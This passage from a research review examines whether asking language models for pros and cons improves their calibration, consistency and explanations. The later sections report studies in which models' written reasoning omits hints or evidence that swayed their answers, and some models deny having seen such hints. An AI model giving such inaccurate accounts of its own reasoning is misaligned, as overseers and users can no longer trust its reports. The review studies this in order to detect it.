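Results for newer models are also mixed. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 before and after they solve a problem. Confidence was often more accurate afterward. But on logic problems, Claude became more miscalibrated (ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472) and worse at recognizing its mistakes (AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695).

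The two estimates are slightly awkward to compare because, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out, confidence before thinking is about whether the model can solve the question, while confidence afterward is about whether a particular answer is right. The paper reports that training models to give both estimates, with a separate target for each, improved calibration with little loss of accuracy.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting was less well calibrated on prediction-market questions than simpler models. The paper suggests that the model may have used its extra reasoning to support its first guess. This is plausible, but comparing different models can't isolate the effect of longer thinking. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that larger reasoning budgets can raise confidence faster than accuracy, but it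 limits this claim to small models and questions designed to trap them.

In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025), longer reasoning reduced overconfidence on tasks with many correct answers. As the tasks became harder, models that reasoned briefly found a smaller share of the answers but stayed confident, while models that reasoned at length became less confident. Unlike questions with one answer, these tasks let a model find answers it had missed as it keeps thinking, which directly shows that its first attempt was incomplete.

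The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that longer thinking improves calibration when it uncovers something new, such as an arithmetic mistake or another possible answer. When it only produces more arguments for the same guess, the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate. A pros-and-cons prompt is meant to direct the extra thinking toward arguments the model would otherwise leave out.

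### Trust in its own answers

Whether contrary reasons or longer thinking correct a model's overconfidence depends partly on how the model treats an answer it has already given. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested this by giving six open models multiple-choice questions with proposed answers. They presented the same answer either in the user's message or as the model's own earlier reply, then asked the model to rate how likely the answer was to be correct.

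On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how they expressed their confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. The researchers tested all four options for each question this way, so the answer presented as the model's own was often one it wouldn't have chosen. The effect therefore can't be explained simply by the model having a good reason for its choice. It's also the opposite of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user.

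A model that answers and then lists cons in the same conversation weighs those cons against an answer it is already overconfident in, so it may dismiss a good objection that it would have accepted if someone else had given the answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly suggests that agents are overconfident because they tend to justify an action once they have committed to it.

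Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the model's answer in the user's message before asking for a confidence estimate. This reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by about 0.10 to 0.26 on average. However, three of the four options for each question were wrong, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved the ECE. It isn't clear how much the change helped models tell right answers from wrong ones.

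Presenting the work as another agent's is also not enough by itself to correct overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers received each patch this way, and with the standard prompt they still overestimated its chance of success by 34 to 55 percentage points.

### When an objection dislodges a correct answer

Models can also change their answers too readily when challenged. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, had models answer questions about the latitudes of cities, then showed them advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden. This fits the finding that models favor their own answers. But the models also gave far more weight to opposing advice than to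 supporting advice.

Suppose a model is 80% sure of one of two options, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. The model's odds of being right should fall from 4:1 to about 1.7:1 (4 × 0.3/0.7), so it should keep its answer but be only 63% sure. If it gives the objection too much weight, it may switch to the option that is probably wrong. When the model writes the objection itself, the objection is both its own text and a challenge to its answer, so these experiments don't show whether the model will give it too little weight or too much.

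In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, a 2025 workshop paper, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues required six models to criticize their own answers. Each model wrote a tentative answer, switched to the role of a critic, and then gave a final answer, all within one response. The critic used ideas from ethics, law or psychology, or simply reflected on the answer.

With the psychological critic, which looks for cognitive biases and unsupported confidence, Gemma 3 27B's accuracy rose by 6.12 percentage points on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Its accuracy fell by about 6.10 points on a test of social bias, which requires the model to use the given context and avoid stereotypes.

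| Test | Accuracy before criticism | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong | Accuracy after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (817 questions) | 67.1% | 75 | 25 | 73.2% |
| Social bias (1,100 questions) | 90.0% | 59 | 126 | 83.9% |

The critic corrected about 54% of Gemma's wrong answers on the bias test, compared with 28% on TruthfulQA. But Gemma had given only about 110 wrong answers on the bias test, and about 990 right ones. The critic changed 13% of those right answers to wrong ones, compared with 5% on TruthfulQA.

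Suppose a model starts with accuracy a, and criticism corrects a share c of its wrong answers but changes a share h of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy improves only if c(1 − a) is greater than ha. If c is 60% and h is 10%, criticism will raise a weaker model's accuracy from 60% to 78% but lower a stronger model's from 90% to 87%.

Of the 126 answers that Gemma changed from correct to wrong on the bias test, 122 became "cannot be determined". Li-Chen and colleagues give an example of this kind of change under the psychological critic, but they don't name the model. The model has to say which of two neighbors works as a developer. One has low vision and is unemployed, and the other wears glasses and is an engineer at a large technology company. The model first chose the engineer, which was correct. The critic objected that engineers aren't necessarily developers, and the model changed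 its answer. The objection is true but too weak to justify the change. This kind of mistake, called overcorrection, comes from treating a plausible objection as a strong one.

The paper's example of a successful correction seems to be another case of it. The question is which recent US president was never *Time*'s Person of the Year. The model, again unnamed, first correctly answered Gerald Ford. The critic then falsely claimed that Ford was chosen in 1974, and the model switched to Donald Trump, who was chosen in 2016.

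Gemma's loss on the bias test was the worst result in the study. Criticism raised accuracy on TruthfulQA in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and critic, and on the bias test in 14. Llama 4 Scout with the legal critic improved by 4.0 points on TruthfulQA and 2.7 on the bias test. Simple reflection rarely did much harm, partly because some models hardly changed any answers. Gemma 3 27B, for example, revised only three answers on the whole bias test after simple reflection.

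Requiring an objection is therefore safer if the model can rate the objection as weak and keep its answer. Sedoc and colleagues required a separate verifier to raise at least one challenge, and this didn't lower Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy. But in that test the verifier had to pick the weakest of several specific claims, and Sonnet could defend that claim.

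## Consistency, and decisions that have no answer key

The tests of accuracy, forecasting and calibration compared models' verdicts with known answers. Many decisions that people bring to a chatbot have no known answer, such as whether a man was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of tea, or how much free time a researcher should give up for another peer review. Researchers can still check whether irrelevant changes alter a verdict, whether answers to related questions are consistent, and whether a model raises the considerations that experts think matter. They can also have people or other models grade the advice.

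### What a stable verdict shows

A model's advice can pass every test of stability and still be wrong every time. If the model falsely assumes that repaired washing machines nearly always break down again within months, it will tell the owner to buy a new one however they word the question.

Unstable verdicts are more informative about accuracy than stable ones. If two wordings of a question have the same correct answer and a model answers them differently, at least one of its answers is wrong. If its verdicts differ on a share d of questions, its average accuracy over the two wordings is therefore at most 1 − d/2. A model that changes 20% of its verdicts can be at most 90% accurate, while one that changes none could have any accuracy from 0% to 100%.

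This limit doesn't apply to dilemmas with several defensible verdicts. But if rephrasing the question would have reversed the advice, the person asking still has good reason not to rely on it.

### The same dilemma told differently

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models from 2024 and early 2025 on 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

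Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three were small edits, such as adding a sentence about the weather. Six added a remark that might sway a reader, for example that most of the writer's friends thought the writer had overreacted. The last two retold the story, one in the third person and one in the first person without the forum's slang. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all 100 kept the central conflict.

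On a smaller sample, the researchers changed the instructions instead. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. One variant asked for the explanation first. Another moved the instructions to the system message, where developers usually put general rules for a model. A third gave the model only the post.

| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edits to the post | 7.5% |
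| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| A retelling of the whole story | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions in the system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions | 55.0% |

Even with the same post and prompt, a model's three runs failed to agree on 8.3% of posts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the small edits had no more effect than this noise. The edits probably did have some effect, though, because a single new run would differ from the usual verdict less often than three runs would fail to agree.

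In the post about tea, a small change in wording was enough to change the models' verdicts. A man had tried to talk his girlfriend out of caffeinated tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody. When the post ended with the man saying he had done nothing wrong, instead of asking whether he had done anything wrong, three of the four blamed him.

The 24.3% for retellings is harder to interpret. The study attributes it to point of view, but the original posts were already in the first person, and the first-person retelling still changed 21.3% of verdicts. The third-person version changed 27.3%, only six points more. The available verdicts also changed from the forum's labels, such as "You're the Asshole", to labels about who was "at fault". A person can be at fault without being an asshole, so some of the instability may come from the new labels.

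### Whether more structure made verdicts steadier

Asking for the explanation first is the change closest to a pros-and-cons protocol, because it lets the reasons affect the verdict. It made models slightly less likely to put all the blame on one party (67.2% of verdicts, down from 71.0%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 13% of its verdicts, and Qwen 2.5 changed 30%.

These results don't show which order is better. The study measured how often the two orders gave different verdicts, not whether explaining first made verdicts less sensitive to rewording. The 22.8% also comes from 100 posts that the researchers chose to include equal numbers of four kinds of verdict. This overrepresented posts where everyone or no one was to blame, and verdicts on those posts changed most easily. The figure would probably be lower for the full collection, so it doesn't support the study's claim that instructions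 matter more than the way the story is told.

Removing the instructions had a much larger effect, partly because models often gave practical advice without blaming anyone. A second model sorted these free-form replies into the five verdicts, but it agreed with one human rater only 48% of the time and with another only 56%, so some of the 55% is sorting error. The second model was much more reliable at judging whether a reply blamed the writer at all.

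Longer reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek only slightly more consistent. Claude gave the same verdict under all three structured prompts on 67.8% of posts without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% for the ordinary model and 61.3% for the reasoning version. The gap was larger between OpenAI's o3-mini, at 78.4%, and GPT-4.1, at 58.9%, but these are different models, so reasoning may not be the cause.

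### Taking a side before examining the other

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also looked for early commitment in the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. A model commits early if it takes a side in the first third of its analysis, before considering both parties evenly. Any opening summary of the story doesn't count as analysis.

Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled 58.3% of 9,819 pieces of reasoning as showing early commitment. The rate was 51.2% for Claude, 55.1% for DeepSeek and 68.4% for QwQ. Gemini's labels matched human labels in 87% of the 99 cases checked. However, its instructions included the final verdict, which may have made early hints of that verdict easier to notice.

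A model that favors one side early can still switch later. The paper gives two different figures for how often models rechecked their conclusions, 45.8% in the main text and 85.6% in an appendix. According to the appendix, only 28.4% of the reasoning included a check serious enough that it might have changed the verdict.

A model's verdicts were less consistent when it checked its reasoning more often. They agreed 37.9% of the time when it checked under all three prompts, compared with 76.2% when it never did. Difficult dilemmas probably cause both the checking and the disagreement, so this doesn't mean that checking is harmful.

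A prompt that requires reasons for both sides before a verdict should make early commitment less common. The study didn't test such a prompt. Its explanation-first version asked only for a paragraph of analysis, which a model could use to argue for one side. Even with a prompt that requires both sides, a model could settle on an answer first and then write pros and cons to suit it.

### Putting the pros or the cons first

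If a model gives more weight to whatever it reads first, a list that starts with the pros will favor saying yes. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) tested a similar order effect by describing two candidates with identical traits, one with the good traits listed first and the other with the bad. ChatGPT chose the candidate whose good traits came first 65.5% of the time and the other 31% of the time. Gemini chose each equally often. Claude refused to choose because the candidates were the same, which is arguably the right answer.

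Order seems to matter most when models have little other information to base a choice on. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between two software tools. When both had neutral descriptions, OpenAI's models and DeepSeek picked the first one in 80% to 97% of trials, while Claude picked it in 21%. A fixed rule such as "put the cons first" could therefore push different models in opposite directions.

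The effect of option order can also be small. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), listing an option first made models 2.1 percentage points more likely to choose it. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer to a question in all 33 runs, which included both orders. But GPT-5 mini was much more sensitive to order in follow-up questions, and in one format it shifted 23.3 points toward the last option.

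Order affected models' decisions even in legal cases, where they had substantial arguments to weigh. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* reports that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the decision in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. For almost all the models, this was well above the variation when no arguments were given. Much of the effect did not come from a steady preference for whoever came first, so a simple correction for that preference wouldn't remove it.

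Nobody appears to have published a test that reverses the order of pros and cons a model wrote itself. Such a test would need two parts. One would reorder a finished list to show whether the order affects how the model weighs the reasons. The other would have the model write the cons first, which would also change the reasons themselves, because each one depends on the text before it. A user can already run a pros-and-cons prompt in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a sign that the reasons don't settle the decision.

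### Probabilities that contradict one another

Answers to related questions can be inconsistent even if each one is stable. If a model gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't, we know before the vote that at least one figure is wrong.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) turn this idea into a measure. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, which is possible only if the probabilities behind the odds contradict one another. In one example, a model gave a 40% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the next range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities add up to 78.33%.

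Someone who could bet at these odds would be certain to profit. For a total of 26.11 cents, they could buy two tickets, one for each range, that each pay a third of a dollar if the return falls in that range. They could then sell a similar ticket on the combined range for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the return, leaving a profit of 1.11 cents for a total stake of one dollar. This number also measures how inconsistent the probabilities are, because the smallest adjustment that makes them add up is to raise the two separate probabilities by 1.11 points each and lower the combined one by 1.11 points.

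Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models 14 related questions about each of 100 stock-date pairs, with every question in a separate conversation. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but a forecaster can be perfectly coherent and still be wrong, for example by being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow.

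The researchers then tried different prompts on GPT-OSS-120B. In one, they asked the model to count how often past returns had fallen in each range, start from those proportions, and then use its judgment. Its forecasts became much less coherent with this prompt, but more coherent when the researchers gave it the finished counts. An extra step in a protocol can therefore add contradictions if the model carries it out differently each time. Irrelevant remarks also made the forecasts less coherent, especially a user's guess that the probability was 70%.

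Putting all 14 questions in one prompt removed almost all the incoherence. Averaging five runs helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same in every run. Many of the model's forecasts were contradictory every time.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, from November 2026, tests forecasts by GPT-5.1, which could search the news and was prompted to give one to five reasons for yes and one to five for no. The model also forecast the opposite of each event, sets of outcomes of which exactly one had to happen, and chains of events in which each implied the next. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the total was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root-mean-square error).

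Listing reasons on both sides didn't prevent contradictions. It may still have reduced them, but the study can't show whether it did because it had no version without the lists. The prompt's output format also put the probability before the reasons. If GPT-5.1 followed that order, the written lists came too late to affect the number, although it may have considered similar reasons before it started its answer.

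The researchers trained a smaller model to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind them, then revise the forecasts together. The table compares this method with other ways of correcting the forecasts. Negative numbers are improvements, and the middle column covers both opposites and sets of outcomes.

| Method | Brier score | Probabilities that should total 100% | Chains of events |
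|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reasoning text | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model without a penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Removing the reasoning text hardly affected consistency but eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. This makes sense because a model can tell from arithmetic alone that two probabilities conflict, but it needs other evidence to decide which one to change, and the reasoning provides some. The reasoning text included general explanations and uncertainties as well as pros and cons, so the experiment doesn't show how much the pros and cons contributed. In the last row, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate.

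### Whether the list covers what matters

A list of pros and cons can also be incomplete. *MoReBench* (2025) tests for this with 1,000 moral dilemmas, for which 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for good reasoning. Some criteria cover which considerations a model identifies, and others cover whether it explains how they interact and weighs them against each other. A language model checks whether each response meets the criteria.

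On average, the reasoning of 14 models met 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations and 48% of those for integrating them, and every model did worse at integration. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash overlooked the patients in a dilemma about using AI for mental health care, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to connect students' reliance on AI chess tutors with their chances in the next tournament.

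These scores depend on more than the quality of the reasoning. Longer reasoning has more chances to meet a criterion, and for some commercial models the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning. A perfect score may also be unrealistic, since reasoning that experts wrote and considered high-quality scored only 0.53 out of 1. Equally careful reasoning for the opposite conclusion scored 0.55, so the criteria didn't seem to favor one verdict.

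In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that the test underestimates models because an open-ended answer doesn't have to mention every consideration. They had models write their own lists of criteria for 100 of the dilemmas and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' lists included.

| Model | Score for an open answer | Coverage by a list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
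| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 85.7% |

This is encouraging for pros-and-cons prompts because it suggests that models can name many considerations they leave out of an ordinary answer. But the gain is probably smaller than it looks, because a list got credit for expressing the same idea as an expert's criterion, while an open answer had to satisfy the criterion, which is often harder. The scoring of lists may also be too lenient to separate good ones from mediocre ones, since Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, scored close to Claude.

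The models' lists also contained more than twice as many unique points as the experts' lists. Nearly half of the models' unique points concerned practical wisdom or how to frame the problem, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, the experts had slightly more unique points than the models (917 to 878), so a long list can look more complete than it is.

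Zhu and Lazar also had GPT-5.4 rewrite the 44% of the experts' criteria that it judged too specific, and the models' average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria probably were too narrow, but more general criteria are also easier to meet, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning was better than it first seemed.

### Grading a structured deliberation

When a decision has no written grading criteria, researchers often have a model grade the advice as a whole. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) uses this method to test a much more elaborate protocol. One copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash frames the problem, a second explores options, a third challenges proposals and a fourth combines ideas. Each contribution has one of 14 types, such as "propose", "challenge" or "bridge". The process ends with a decision, the remaining objections, a minority report and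 the conditions for reopening the question.

Prakash compared this with simpler methods on 45 tasks. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, graded the results from 1 to 10 without being told which method had produced them.

| Method | All 45 tasks | Five routine tasks | Average tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured deliberation | 8.24 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 8.58 | 9,458 |
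| One model answering alone | 8.84 | 7.88 | 3,809 |

The structured version scored 0.49 points higher than debate, but the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.10 to +1.12, so it could be due to chance. On the 40 non-routine tasks, the gain was 0.95 points and statistically clear (+0.41 to +1.54). More than 60% of that gain came from ten software design tasks, on which the debates scored only 5.78. The average gain on the other 30 was about half a point. The overall result may therefore be due as much to the debates' poor performance on software design as to good deliberation.

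A single model beat the structured version overall and on six of the seven types of task, using about 1/62 of the tokens. The structured version did better only on tasks that required combining information spread across several perspectives, scoring 9.56 to the single model's 9.25. That difference was statistically significant, but there were only five such tasks.

The typed contributions may not have helped even when several models worked together. A version without them scored 8.32 and one without the four roles scored 8.61, compared with 8.24 for the full system. But Prakash ran the two reduced versions on only 25 of the tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the full system's.

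No humans checked the grades, and a Google model may favor the style of other Google models. People don't always agree about overall quality either. The two legal experts chose the same argument only slightly more often than chance. People seem to agree more on specific questions. When two experts separately judged whether answers met individual MoReBench criteria, they mostly agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75.

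Prakash's counts of what each answer contained are more specific than the grades, and they don't show an advantage for structured deliberation. It was the only method that produced minority reports, which it did in 98% of cases, but its instructions required one. The single model listed an average of 10.5 risks and 7.3 objections per task, while structured deliberation listed 4.3 and 3.8.

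## Whether the listed reasons explain the verdict

Suppose a model lists the pros and cons of repairing a broken washing machine, rates them and recommends the repair. Calling this advice well explained could mean that the list is readable, that the verdict follows from the ratings, or that the list shows why the model reached its verdict. If the owner's message began, "I'd hate to throw it out," the model might have settled on a repair because of that remark and then rated the reasons to match. The list would still be readable and the ratings would still favor a repair, but the list would omit the remark that decided the verdict.

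| Method | Is the record readable? | Does the verdict follow from it? | Does it show why the model judged as it did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chain of thought | Usually | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Guided Reasoning | Yes | Usually, but no rule ensures it | Not necessarily |
| Formula over an argument map | Yes, if the map is small | Always | Only for the final calculation |

A model's answer need not follow from the chain of thought before it. The model can generate reasons for one option and then output the other.

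In Guided Reasoning, the client drafts an answer that is supposed to reflect its ratings, but no formula connects the two. Betz argues that the client can "faithfully explain" its deliberation because it has the written record. In his Klinefelter example, the AI says it gave conflicting answers because it failed to see that the two wordings described the same condition. The record contains both answers but not the cause of the difference. The model might have learned what the syndrome is and still give different answers because its output is partly random.

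### What contestability guarantees

With a formula, a user can check that the verdict follows from the record by repeating the calculation. A user can also change the record and see what happens. Freedman and colleagues define two properties that make argumentative language models contestable:

- Raising a pro's base score never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising a con's base score never raises it.
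- Adding a pro never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding a con never raises it.

An argument can be a pro or a con even if it isn't directly linked to the claim. It is a con if the path from it to the claim contains an odd number of attacks, and a pro if the number is even, as when it objects to a con.

DF-QuAD has both properties because making an argument stronger never weakens what it supports or strengthens what it attacks. As a change moves up the tree, it keeps its direction at each support link and reverses at each attack link, so two reversals restore the original direction.

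Freedman and colleagues give an example in which Mixtral's arguments led the system to reject a true claim. The con had a base score of 0.9 but contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true". With one reason on each side and a neutral base score for the claim, the claim's final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (pro − con). The correction then changes the verdict for any pro scored above 0.5 and no higher than 0.9. With a pro at 0.7, for instance, the strength rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

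This is an advantage over arguing with a chatbot, which may ignore a good objection or accept a bad one. But the properties guarantee only the direction of a change, not that it will be large enough to flip the verdict. They also hold when the user is wrong, so someone who mistakes a sound objection for a fallacy can lower its score and turn a correct verdict into an incorrect one. Freedman and colleagues left tests with human users for future work.

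*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a website that lets people do this themselves. A user can move a slider to change the confidence in an argument, or add a new pro or con, and the site recalculates the verdict. Users can also type information into a chat, which the system turns into supporting or attacking arguments. The guarantee doesn't cover that conversion, so if the system mistakes a user's objection for support, the formula will move the verdict in the wrong direction.

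### The ratings remain unexplained

The formula shows exactly how a con rated 0.9 affected the verdict. It doesn't explain why the model chose that con over another or rated it 0.9, although most of the judgement took place in those two steps.

A language model's ratings of argument strength may not track the quality of the arguments very well. *Belief Engine* (2026) tests a system on 100 short arguments that crowdworkers had rated for quality. The system extracted at least one claim from 97 of them and correctly identified whether the strongest claim was a pro or a con in 94. But the language model's strength ratings had a correlation of only 0.089 with the crowd's quality ratings. A separate classifier reached 0.720, so the crowd's ratings were not too noisy to predict. A high-quality argument doesn't always deserve to change someone's mind, so the model may have been rating something other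 than quality, but a user who sees only the number can't tell whether it was.

Freedman and Toni, two of the researchers behind argumentative language models, have since tested whether models can identify what drives their own choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026), they had four models, each with and without extended thinking, choose between two options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high on efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The models also named the attribute that mattered most. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each language model's choices on 400 problems, then used it to predict choices on 100 new ones and to estimate which attribute was decisive.

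The statistical model predicted 80.4% of the new choices, so the language models were fairly systematic. But the attribute they named as decisive matched the estimated one only 61.0% of the time. Part of this shortfall comes from how the researchers measured it. They estimated the decisive attribute for the option the statistical model predicted, so when the language model chose the other option, its stated reason could hardly match. If it never matched in those cases, it matched in about 76% of the rest. The estimated attribute is also a reconstruction, not a direct observation of what happened inside the language model.

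Rating every reason separately didn't help. Freedman and Toni also had each model rate how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1, much as an argumentative language model rates its reasons. The highest-rated attribute matched the one estimated to be most decisive 61.3% of the time. The models' stated reasons weren't random, though. When they replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging, the models named symmetry as the most important attribute only 0.3% of the time.

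*Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained models to make choices using fixed weights for different attributes, then asked the models to report those weights without making a choice that could reveal them. The researchers conclude that models can describe complex internal processes behind their decisions. But these weights had been trained into the models, and an ordinary model's reasons for preferring a repair may be much less orderly.

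### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

The best-known early evidence of unfaithful reasoning came from Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman in 2023. They added text to prompts to bias models toward a particular answer. The models' answers shifted, but their chains of thought didn't mention the added text. Researchers have since run many variations of this test, for example by telling a model that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B and explains the choice entirely in terms of the question, its explanation has left out the expert's opinion, which influenced the answer.

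Later tests on reasoning models found similar omissions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they had not seen a hint that had clearly affected their answers. A reasoning model produces two texts, its thinking and its answer, and the two can differ a great deal. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced an open model. The hint appeared in the thinking in 87.9% of these cases, in the answer in only 32.9%, and in neither in 11.8%.

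This matters for pros-and-cons prompts because the list normally appears in the answer. A reasoning model's thinking may mention the owner's reluctance to throw out the machine, while the table in its answer covers only costs and electricity. Anyone who wants to know what influenced the verdict would do better to read the thinking as well, if the company shows it.

These percentages depend on what researchers count as mentioning a hint. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, a keyword was enough, so reasoning could be counted without stating that the hint had changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares two ways of grading the same kind of test. By one, 69.7% of the reasoning was faithful, and by the other, 82.6%.

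Researchers also disagree about whether omitting a hint makes reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This seems reasonable if the hint led the model to look at option B and the arguments it then found really did lead it to choose B. The explanation would then be incomplete, but not false. But it could still mislead the owner of the washing machine, because correcting the listed reasons wouldn't remove the influence of the missing one.

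### Removing one news article at a time

Hints are artificial, so a more realistic test is to change the evidence a model is supposed to use. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) did this in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained for forecasting. They took 354 questions that came with news articles, removed one article at a time, and measured how much the forecast and the written reasoning changed. If the reasoning shows what the forecast depends on, removing an influential article should change both the forecast and the reasoning.

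They ran each prompt three times and averaged the stated probabilities. They measured how much the reasoning changed by comparing its words and character sequences with the original's, then subtracting the variation that occurs when the model answers the same prompt again.

Across 1,303 comparisons, the size of the change in the forecast correlated only weakly with the size of the change in the reasoning (Spearman rank correlation of 0.215). The forecast moved by more than five percentage points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

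That 23% is a rough figure. Averages of three runs can easily differ by five points by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to disclose in the reasoning. Measuring overlap in wording can also miss a small but important edit, such as "likely" becoming "unlikely", and can show a large change when a passage has been reworded but gives the same reasons.

The same model was much more open about its use of fake evidence. The researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. The model adopted the misleading evidence and cited it in 81.2% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5% (12 questions). This is reassuring about transparency, but the model showed poor judgement in accepting the misleading evidence about 84% of the time. The finding also fits the results on hints, because a model can mention a source it has used without showing how much its verdict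 depends on that source.

A user can run a similar test on a list of pros and cons by removing the fact behind one reason from the prompt and asking again several times. If the verdict never changes, that reason was probably less important than the model rated it. Deleting the reason from the finished list is less informative, because the model can still use the fact in the prompt.

### Whether arguments on both sides help a judge

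Even if the reasons don't explain the model's verdict, they might help someone check it. But in the Palta experiment, model-written reasons brought people's ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. Those reasons were only two sentences long, and longer arguments with evidence could be more useful.

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested this with arguments written by people. Fourteen writers read long passages, mostly science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. They then argued for either the correct answer to a question or a tempting wrong one, and picked out short quotations as evidence. Another 194 people had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always search the passage, and some also saw the quotations, with or without the arguments.

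People were most accurate with the quotations alone, and in a follow-up survey of 91 participants, a quarter said they mistrusted the arguments. With the quotations, people didn't have to search a long story for the relevant parts, while the arguments mostly added the writers' interpretations of those parts. The two writers also worked separately, so neither pointed out the flaws in the other's case, a weakness shared by many lists of pros and cons.

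In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposing statements about obscure scientific and technological developments. Each copy made three short contributions and could respond to the other. Before reading the debate, human and AI judges chose the statement they believed, and they chose again afterwards.

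| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes were statistically significant for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but not for Gemini or Claude. When a single copy of Claude Opus argued for one statement and people could question it, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Hearing both sides therefore seems to have helped people more than hearing one.

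The 16-point gain makes the human result look stronger than it is. Of 92 people, 38 answered correctly before the debate and 53 after it, so they started below the 50% expected from guessing. The 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so they may not have done better than guessing even after the debate. The researchers had also deliberately started about half the participants with a false belief about the general topic, which the debates could then correct.

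The models could probably have answered most of the questions correctly without debate, so debate could correct fewer answers and spoil more. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. This would explain why earlier experiments often found a benefit when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, but not when everyone had the same information. Gemma's fall from 72.3% to below chance is also a reason not to use a small, cheap model to check a stronger model's pros and cons.

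The 2022 results suggest adding a quotation or a figure to each reason, so that a person can check more than the argument. For example, "The repair shop quoted 180 dollars" is more useful than "The repair is cheap."

### Counting the pros and cons

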